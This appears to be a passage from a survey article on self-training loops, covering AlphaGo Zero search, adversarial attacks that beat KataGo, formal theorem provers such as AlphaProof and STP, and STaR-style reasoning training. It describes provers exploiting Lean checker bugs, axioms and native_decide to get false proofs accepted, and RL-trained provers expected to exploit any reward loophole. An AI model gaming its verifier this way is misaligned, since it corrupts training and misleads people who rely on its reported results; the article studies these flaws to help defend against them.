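Search added 2,130 Elo points to the final version, which had trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. It probably added less during training, when each search took only 0.4 seconds. Without search, the network still nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had learned from human games. The network had learned much of what earlier searches had found.

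The benefit of search varies with the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero, a later program, always played the video game Ms. Pacman better with search than without it, but that longer searches helped much less than in Go. Search can also make up for examining fewer positions if the network chooses them well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it played, searched 70 million.

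### When search repeats the network's mistakes

If each move in the example had returned its average value every time, the search would first have tried B on its 15th simulation. If it had stopped after 10, A would have received eight simulations, C two and B none. The label for B, the best move, would then have been 0%, worse than the network's original 10%. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that AlphaZero doesn't guarantee an improvement when it can run only a few simulations.

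A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero provides such a guarantee through how it chooses moves to examine and how it builds its labels. But *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the guarantee requires accurate value estimates. If the network misjudges every position that the search reaches in the same way, more simulations repeat the mistake with greater confidence. The search can correct the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

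Too little exploration can also keep a good move out of the labels. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that the search could try any move. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also picked moves at random in proportion to the number of simulations each had received, which produced more varied positions. Neither measure helps if the search tries a good move but the network misjudges the positions that follow.

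As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. The test detects a general loss of strength, but not a weakness that neither network exploits. Anthony and colleagues used no such test and saw steady improvement.

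### An opponent that improves at the same rate

Self-play has no fixed schedule of difficulty, unlike Lee and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, so nobody has to measure how hard the next problems can safely be. Every game starts from the same empty board, and problems become harder because both players improve. The program always plays an opponent of about its own strength, so even a very weak program wins some games and learns from them.

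Within each game, positions near the end are also easier to label than those near the start. A few moves from the end, the search can often reach the final result, while the label for an opening position depends on judgements about the rest of the game. In Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a grid, Kong and colleagues' program became consistently accurate only late in the game, when few squares remained.

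A drawback of self-play is that nobody chooses which skills the program practises. AlphaGo Zero learned *ladders* (capturing sequences that can run across the whole board) only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. If neither player ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the program may never learn to handle it.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

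In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring.

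The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacking program isn't good at Go in general and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the program's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

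In most of the lost games, KataGo predicted a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. The search kept propagating a bad value estimate, as described above.

KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that self-play had not corrected this error because ring-shaped groups rarely arise in it, and the network doesn't generalise well enough from other fights between groups. A shared misjudgement can also keep such positions rare. If both players rate a ring as safe, the attacker has no reason to surround it, play moves elsewhere, and the game's result doesn't correct the error.

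An exact result can correct the network's judgement only of positions that occur in games, or of positions similar enough for it to generalise. If rings decided one self-play game in 100,000, the network could misjudge every such game with almost no effect on its average accuracy. Similarly, Shin and colleagues' models failed on long runs of digits because no assembled label contained such runs.

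Kong and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. In Connect Four, their program matched the solver 58.9% of the time in positions reached by random moves and 78.5% of the time in its own games. In Chomp on a 9×10 board, the figures were 50.0% and 60.9%. The random samples contained only 56 and 34 positions, and such positions may also be harder. When the researchers added the solver's best moves to the training targets, accuracy in full Chomp games on that board rose to 94.8%, so the network could learn much better play than ordinary self-play had taught it.

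### Attempts to remove it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings of stones. The rules still decided the results, so nobody had to supply the right moves. Soon the original attack almost never worked, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others:

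- **More starting positions.** By May 2024, KataGo had trained on many more rings, and they made up a few tenths of a percent of its starting positions. A new attacker, which built larger rings, still won 56% of games against 65,536 simulations per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained one won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.
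- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a transformer on its own self-play games instead. An attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

All three defences made attacks harder, and defending against a known attack took little compute. But a program that learned to handle one kind of ring did not reliably handle another, although people find the differences minor. Given the transformer result, the type of network is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against copies of itself may give a program little incentive to explore.

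*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the success rate of the original cyclic attacker, which had averaged 70.44%. This result is limited evidence of a general fix, because Tseng and colleagues often broke defences by training a new attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings. It exploited the *superko* rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule prohibited the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations and worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the superko rule did. The shape is fairly common and usually harmless, so the network had seen it often, but rarely in positions where the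 rule mattered.

Starting self-play from chosen positions can help when someone knows what the training is missing. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a KataGo run that started games from positions in a single difficult Go problem, without telling the program which moves human experts considered best. Rings of stones are harder to cover this way because they vary in size, in the empty space they enclose, and in the state of the groups inside and outside them. KataGo's developer points out that the number of combinations is enormous, and he expects any one attacker to find one or two that work and then stop looking.

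## Formal theorem proving, where a proof checker tests every label

In formal mathematics, the label is a complete proof, and a program can check all of it, whereas in Go only the result of a game is exact. A training loop that keeps only the proofs that pass therefore carries no false proofs into the next round. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank formal verifiers as the strongest training signal and observe that the gains demonstrated so far follow the ranking.

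A *prover*, a model that looks for proofs, gets no new proof to learn from when every attempt at a statement fails. It also needs a supply of statements to prove, because no single statement leads to the rest of mathematics the way the empty board leads to every position in Go.

### What an accepted proof certifies

A *proof assistant* is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The main systems in this section use one called Lean, together with Mathlib, its library of proved theorems. Here is a short theorem in Lean:

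```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states that 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² for all real numbers *a* and *b*. The proof after `by` uses the fact that a square is never negative (the library theorem `sq_nonneg`). So (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*² is at least zero, and `nlinarith` does the remaining algebra.

`nlinarith` is a *tactic*, a small program that moves a proof forward. Tactics build a data structure that encodes the whole argument, and a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that structure (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The kernel rejects the result if it isn't a proof, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the model that chose them. This makes *b* zero in the filter formula from the first section.

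This guarantee covers only the statement as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the intended problem.

### Search with and without training

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied expert iteration to Lean. They used a 774-million-parameter language model already trained on web text, mathematics and human-written proofs from Mathlib. The model suggested tactics, and a search tried them, prioritizing goals that seemed to need only a short proof. Each proof attempt could explore up to 512 goals, with eight suggested tactics per goal.

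In every round, the researchers ran one proof search on each of about 25,000 Mathlib statements. They then retrained the original base model on the human proofs plus every distinct step the searches had found so far. After eight rounds, more than 90% of the training data was model-generated, and the share of held-out Mathlib statements that the model proved in one attempt had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%.

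Expert iteration outperformed a second run that kept searching but never retrained, even against the researchers' estimate of what search alone would have achieved with the extra computation. The advantage is smaller when the models get many tries. With 64 attempts per statement, the model that started the loop proved 72.0% and the final one 75.8%. Training helped partly by making proofs that were already within reach easier to find.

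Polu and colleagues tested whether the loop could also reach harder problems by writing a program that generates inequalities from well-known ones. The difficulty level was the number of nested combinations, from zero to six. They generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, 800 at each level, and supplied proofs only for 100 separate easy ones at level 1. Expert iteration eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at level 6, while search alone proved none.

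The researchers also wrote 327 textbook and competition exercises in Lean by hand, again without proofs, to improve results on *miniF2F*, a benchmark of formalised competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 33.6% of the benchmark's 244 test problems before expert iteration, 35.2% after expert iteration with Mathlib statements alone, and 36.6% with the inequalities and exercises added. The model never proved 227 of the 327 exercises, which Polu and colleagues take as a sign that their set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

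The checker doesn't test one kind of label in this loop. The model also learns to predict how long a proof each goal needs, and the researchers labelled every goal that the search had visited but failed to prove as infinitely hard. They note that some of those goals may be provable, since a failed search doesn't show that no proof exists. Any wrong labels can turn later searches away from promising goals, but they can't make Lean's kernel accept a false proof.

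### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a statement succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts produce at least one proof, and so a label, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1,000 attempts, this gives:

- for *p* = 1%, 1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%
- for *p* = 0.001%, 1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 1.0%

Given 10,000 statements with *p* = 1%, a prover will prove practically all of them. With *p* = 0.001%, it will prove about 100, and each statement would need about 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance of getting a label. If *p* is zero, as it is for a false statement, no number of attempts will produce a label.

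For a statement this hard, making ten times as many attempts helps about as much as raising *p* tenfold. A developer has to run the extra attempts separately for each statement, while training can raise *p* for many statements at once. This is probably why expert iteration reached level 6 and search alone did not. But expert iteration needs statements at intermediate levels, because a prover whose *p* is tiny for every statement has almost nothing to train on. Similarly, the bound that Liu and colleagues derived for verified labels does not guarantee that a model with very low initial accuracy will improve.

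Polu and colleagues name two main difficulties in theorem proving that board games don't have. A prover chooses each step from infinitely many possibilities. It also has no opponent of its own strength, so when it can't prove a statement, it has no obvious way to get an easier one.

### Proving a hard theorem through lemmas

A *lemma* is an intermediate result on the way to a theorem. If a proof has five steps and the model finds each one 10% of the time, it finds all five in a single attempt with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the model instead writes down the lemmas it needs, it can work on the five pieces separately. With 200 attempts per piece, or 1,000 in total, it is almost certain to prove all of them.

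A false or useless lemma wastes computation but can't produce a wrong label, because the kernel checks the assembled proof. Shin and colleagues' rule for joining block sums had no such check and failed whenever a carry crossed between blocks.

The hard part is guessing the right lemmas. Polu and colleagues' model came up with mostly shallow lemmas, with proofs of only a few steps, and could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. Later developers trained provers in this skill. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) uses reinforcement learning to split theorems into subgoals, and *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a prover that sets its own subgoals during the search.

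### A model that writes its own conjectures

Another remedy is to have a model write new statements of suitable difficulty. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP* (short for Self-play Theorem Prover), report that ordinary expert iteration soon levels off because the prover finds too few new proofs. They trained a language model in two roles, *conjecturer* and prover. A round goes like this:

1. The conjecturer reads a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement.
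2. The prover attempts these conjectures, along with unproved statements from an existing dataset.
3. Lean checks the proofs, and the prover trains on the correct ones.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover can only just prove.

"Only just" means that some of the prover's attempts succeed, but not many. This excludes trivial conjectures, which the prover nearly always proves, and false ones, which it never proves. As the prover improves, conjectures that were hard become easy and drop out, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones. The conjecturer's role is similar to that of the opponent in self-play, except that it helps the prover instead of trying to beat it. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most existing theory of self-play covers only opponents that compete.

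After generating 51.3 billion tokens (word fragments) in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook dataset. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems but only 8 of 644 in PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

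A low success rate is an imperfect sign that a conjecture is useful, because a statement can also be hard to prove when it is long and contrived, and practice on such statements may not help the model prove anything else. *STP* therefore filters its conjectures for elegance. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures still tend to collapse onto a few topics however varied the starting theorems are, and its training can become unstable as the data keeps changing. When the conjectures collapse this way, the training data covers fewer topics even though every label is correct.

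*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models also stop improving over long runs, and that most of them reward a new problem based only on how often the solver solves it.

Conjecturers have also added less to provers that were already strong. *GAR* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a problem generator alongside two such provers. The share of miniF2F problems they solved within 32 attempts rose by an average of 4.2% in relative terms. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, improved from 22.6% to 25.8% on *ProofNet*, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

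### AlphaProof and 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind took most of their statements from existing mathematics. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a step called *auto-formalisation*. It produced many versions of each problem, about 80 million formal statements in total. Their prover, AlphaProof, then learned to prove them much as AlphaZero learned board games.

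AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. For each position in a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search uses both to decide which tactics to try. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts that all need proofs, the search bases the position's value on the part with the longest remaining proof.

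*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the translator was right on the first try only 60% of the time. Mistranslations do not make the labels wrong, because a mistranslated statement is still a precise statement that is either provable or not. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so a false statement could yield a correct label instead of using up attempts indefinitely. During the main training, half of its attempts were to disprove a statement.

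A program called the matchmaker selected the statements AlphaProof worked on, using settings that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement. The first attempt at a statement used 250 search simulations, and each failure raised the number for the next attempt by 17%, up to 16,000 after 27 failures. Statements labelled "interesting", presumably those AlphaProof proved only some of the time, had a weight of 1. Undecided statements had a weight of 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001, and disproved ones zero. The matchmaker thus selected among existing statements roughly as STP's selection rule selects among new ones.

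The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU AI chips for 20 days. During training, the share of statements that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily, and AlphaProof needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations per problem, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. People had written all the test problems in Lean, so these problems did not depend on the translator.

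Some of the solutions are surprisingly short. Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two main steps. It applies a standard inequality between weighted averages, then calls `nlinarith` with a handful of hints.

### Training on variants of one problem

When search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof trained further. A language model wrote many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these with the same method as before. This training helps if it raises *p* on the target problem. Raising *p* from 0.001% to 1%, for example, increases the chance of finding a proof within 1,000 attempts from 1% to almost 100%.

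Simonds and Yoshiyama's model also practised on easier versions of integrals, but with an approximate numerical check. Here Lean checks every proof. The results on past IMO problems, which exclude geometry, were:

| Method and computation per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
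| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

The attempts with variants used 100 times as much computation, 50 TPU-days rather than 12 TPU-hours, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain a longer search without variants would have achieved. The gain also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, about four in five problems remained unsolved even after 500 TPU-days per problem.

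At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation took days, far longer than the contestants had.

### The strongest provers in 2026

Scores have risen quickly since then. *h1* (2026) cites a January 2026 announcement from the company Logical Intelligence that its prover Aleph had solved PutnamBench, less than a year after STP solved 8 of its problems. By 30 September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems on the benchmark's leaderboard reported proofs of all 672 problems in its current Lean version: Aleph Prover, Humanfia, Forall, Midas Prover and an entry by NEAR AI that uses the language model DeepSeek V4. Some problems ask for an answer, and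 the five systems did not all follow the same rules about those answers.

PutnamBench can therefore no longer separate the best provers. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the progress came from training on self-generated proofs, since a stronger general language model or more computation per problem can also improve a prover. This training has remained in use. *Bourbaki* describes how Goedel-Prover (2025) auto-formalised a large set of problems and trained a series of provers, each of which learned from the proofs that earlier ones had found.

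### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

If the reported proofs are valid, every statement in PutnamBench is provable as written. Some may still be easier than the problems they stand for. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates how this happens with a theorem from calculus, that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) has a maximum. It gives three versions in Lean:

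- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point and says that some point *x* has a value at least as high as that of every other point.
- The second leaves out the requirement that the set contain a point. It is false, because the empty set has no maximum.
- The third says that for every point *y*, some point *x* has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself.

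Lean accepts all three as well-formed. In a pilot study in the same paper, a leading auto-formaliser changed the meaning of 19% of the graduate-level analysis statements it formalised.

Lean's conventions cause many such errors. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives zero. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, mistakes about how Lean represents numbers and operators account for 103 of the misformalisations (35.4%). Other errors come from the mathematical literature, where a statement may contain a typo or not say what its writer intended, and even a perfect translation would preserve these errors.

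Well-known benchmarks have the same defects. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in miniF2F that nobody could prove as written, and others with a much simpler goal than the original. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two IMO problems their final model solved was a much weaker version of the real one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that a program could certify, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Many versions share the same problems, so these figures don't give an error rate. In the subsets they corrected, the defects had raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

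The main danger for training is that mistranslated statements that are easy to prove crowd out the useful ones. Suppose a translator produces 1,000 statements, of which 600 are faithful, 100 are trivially true by mistake and 300 are false. If the prover can prove 10% of the faithful statements and all of the trivial ones, it collects 60 useful proofs and 100 trivial ones. The trivial statements' share thus rises from 10% of the translations to 62.5% of the accepted labels. The kernel can't correct this, because all the proofs are valid. AlphaProof gives very little weight to statements it has already mastered, and STP favors conjectures that are hard to prove. Both practices should limit the damage.

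### Loopholes in the checking

The kernel checks the proofs that reach it, but a training program may rely on a message from another part of Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success when no finished proof had passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench.

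A prover can also bypass the kernel's checks in other ways. The tactic `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. A problem file may also contain an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything.

Any such loophole makes *b* nonzero and produces the kind of wrong label that does a training loop the most harm. A trick that works on one statement often works on many, including those that the prover can't prove without it. Each success becomes a training example, so the next prover uses the trick more often. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

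Lean's developers and users have since released *comparator*, a stricter checker that permits only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics such as `native_decide`. It doesn't cover every case, since the `apply?` bug was deeper and had to be fixed in Lean itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation, because a check only at the end can reject false proofs but can't undo what the prover has learned from them.

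## Chains of reasoning kept when the final answer is correct

Lean can check every step of a proof, but most reasoning is written only in ordinary language, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one but can't easily judge the steps in between. A developer can still train a model on its own chains of thought by keeping those that end in the right answer. Someone has to supply the answers in advance, so the model generates only the reasoning. If the answer key is right, every final answer in the training data is right too, but some of the reasoning may be wrong.

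### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), applied this idea to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. A round has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem.
2. A program discards every chain whose answer differs from the known one.
3. The researchers train the original pretrained model on the chains that remain.
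4. The resulting model attempts the problems again in the next round.

Each round collects a new set of chains, so a bad chain stays in the training data only if a later model generates it again.

The model learns nothing from problems it fails, so the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. To get past this, the researchers added *rationalisation*. They show the model the right answer to a problem it failed and ask for a chain of reasoning that leads to it. If the chain ends in that answer, they keep the chain but delete the hint from the training example, which then looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

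One task was adding numbers of one to five digits, with the working written out digit by digit. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without rationalisation, it learned one length at a time, doing poorly on each until it was good at the next shorter one. The training problems mixed all five lengths, and this order arose because the filter passed only those the model could already solve.

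With rationalisation, the model learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. Overall accuracy was 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working. In another run, the researchers added longer sums around round 20. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never practised, but training became less stable for reasons the researchers could not identify.

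They also tested CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Known answers only, no reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. On GSM8K, the accepted chains covered only about a quarter of the training problems, and rationalisation barely increased that share.

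### ReST-EM and early saturation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar loop called ReST-EM on Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate. They also sampled 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset and kept those that passed a set of tests. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they retrained the base model every round.

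Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than extra sampling. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to a small set of problems. Later rounds gave them new solutions to the same questions, whereas Lee and colleagues' models got longer sums every round.

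Nevertheless, on about 5,000 MATH problems with one solution each, training on the model's own solutions gave higher accuracy than training on human-written ones.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The filter formula from the first section applies here if a chain counts as correct only when its reasoning is sound. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 200 of 1,000 five-option questions and guesses on the other 800. About 160 of the guesses are right, so the filter keeps 360 chains, of which 44% are unsound. It keeps all of the sound chains (*a* = 1) and a fifth of the unsound ones (*b* = 0.2), which multiplies the odds of a sound chain by five, from 1:4 to 5:4.

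GPT-J's score of 36.6% on CommonsenseQA is consistent with this picture. A model that reasons soundly on 21% of questions and guesses at random on the rest would get that score, and 43% of its accepted chains would be unsound. But Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30%, which is better than random guessing. A model that guesses that well would need to reason soundly on only 9% of questions to score 36.6%, and 74% of its accepted chains would be unsound.

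The later rise to 72.5% doesn't show how much of the reasoning was sound, because training on chains that reached the right answer by luck could also make a model better at guessing. In a small study of questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the reasoning from after training higher. Some accepted chains still just stated that the answer must have some property and asserted that one option had it, without giving a reason.

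Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number. If 1% of unsound chains reach the right number, the model in the example gets only 8 lucky answers alongside its 200 sound ones. But on problems so hard that it reasons soundly on only 2 in 1,000, it gets about 10 lucky answers, and 83% of the accepted chains are unsound. The filter therefore works worst on problems the model has only begun to solve, which are the ones it needs to progress to the next level.

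Taking more samples can let in more chains that reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning. Ten random guesses at a question with five options have an 89% chance of including the right answer. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more chains, they got more correct answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working degenerated until it was meaningless and the model stopped improving, even though every final answer in its training data was correct.

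Rationalisation carries a similar risk, because a model that has seen the answer can end almost any chain with it. In arithmetic, wrong working still usually led to a wrong final answer, so the filter removed it. Singh and colleagues left rationalisation out of ReST-EM after finding in preliminary experiments that it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

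Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this error by hand. They read the chains that reached the right answer on problems a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and a version trained by reinforcement learning had one for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems (leaving out an ambiguous case) and the trained version had one for 4 of 6.

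So for between 4% and 33% of these problems, none of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. The share of unsound chains could be much higher, because a problem counts as sound here if even one of its chains is sound. If a problem had one sound chain and twenty that reached the right answer by luck, a training loop that kept all 21 would train mostly on unsound reasoning.

### Why better models get more to learn from

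Liu and colleagues' bound for verified labels, introduced in the section on arithmetic, describes loops like these. They assume that each round produces the model that gives the accepted answers the highest probability. With unlimited questions, this model would be perfect after one round, because it would reproduce only accepted answers. Real models improve more slowly, which is why the theory focuses on limited data.

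The bound on the next model's accuracy is 1 − *γ* − *K*/√(*nx*), where *x* is the current model's accuracy, *n* is the number of questions and *K* is a constant. A model that improves from 20% to 80% gets four times as many accepted answers, which halves the last term. Going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more accepted answers. The guaranteed gains therefore shrink, and they eventually stop because even a perfect model gets no more than *n* answers accepted, so the last term never falls below *K*/√*n*.

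In the earlier example, *γ* is 0 and *K*/√*n* is 0.1, which guarantees improvement for starting accuracies between about 1% and 89%. With a quarter as many questions, *K*/√*n* doubles to 0.2 and the range narrows to between 4% and 77%. With less than about a fifteenth as many questions, improvement is not guaranteed at any starting accuracy.

The bound assumes that, for all but a share *γ* of questions, the model's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of its average accuracy. A dataset that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones would need a large *γ*. The theory also assumes that every accepted answer is correct, so it doesn't account for flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

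Liu and colleagues then ran three rounds with six language models on GSM8K and on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises:

| Model (parameters) | GSM8K, before and after | DeepMind Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 3.0%, 2.7% | 18.9%, 36.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 6.1%, 5.6% | 37.0%, 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 10.4%, 13.6% | 55.9%, 70.4% |
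| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 18.1%, 20.2% | 74.0%, 83.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 27.5%, 30.7% | 85.1%, 92.8% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 38.6%, 43.8% | 97.9%, 96.7% |

The models that began with very low or very high accuracy got slightly worse, as the theory suggests. But starting accuracy explains only part of the pattern. Two models, one on each dataset, began at 18% to 19%, and one gained 2 points while the other gained 17.

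The amount of data mattered too. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. It reached 32.9% when the model could make up to 16 attempts at each of the 2,400 questions.

### When an easy-to-hard order helps

Liu and colleagues also compared using a harder level of questions in each round with drawing equally from all levels every round, keeping the total number of questions the same. Suppose a model solves 40% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 400 accepted answers if all are easy but only 250 if half are hard. Training on the larger first batch can produce a better model, which then solves more of the hard questions in the next round.

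They prove that the easy-to-hard order has a better guarantee under conditions that include the following:

- **Moderate gaps between levels.** If the levels are almost equally hard, the order makes little difference. If they are far apart, the model gets few answers accepted after each step up.
- **Predictable gaps.** The more the difficulty ratios between neighbouring levels vary from a regular pattern, the more questions the order needs to pay off.
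- **Enough questions.** As the number of questions falls towards a critical value, the range of starting accuracies for which the order has a better guarantee shrinks sharply.
- **A suitable starting model.** Its accuracy has to be high enough for the first rounds to produce useful data, but not so high that the guarantee promises no further gain.

Because these conditions compare only lower bounds, the experiments carry more weight here.

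In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to find the length of the shortest path through a network. When its starting accuracy was 35% to 55%, the easy-to-hard order usually began to give better results at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on ten kinds of DeepMind Mathematics exercises, each with easy, medium and hard versions. The researchers varied the schedule from an equal mixture in every round to a strict sequence of one level per round.

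A schedule between the strict sequence and the equal mixture scored highest on nine of the ten kinds of exercise. Its largest gain over the equal mixture was 17 points, but several gains were under 1 point and could be noise. The strict sequence did worse than the mixture on four kinds, by up to 6.6 points. The researchers had left out exercises whose levels were too similar or on which the schedule made little difference, so these results don't show how often an easy-to-hard order helps. The results suggest keeping some questions from other levels in each round.

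### Does this training add abilities?

In the board-game programs, search could find moves the network alone would not have chosen. STaR without rationalisation and ReST-EM only select from chains of reasoning the model already generates, so it is unclear how much they can improve the model.

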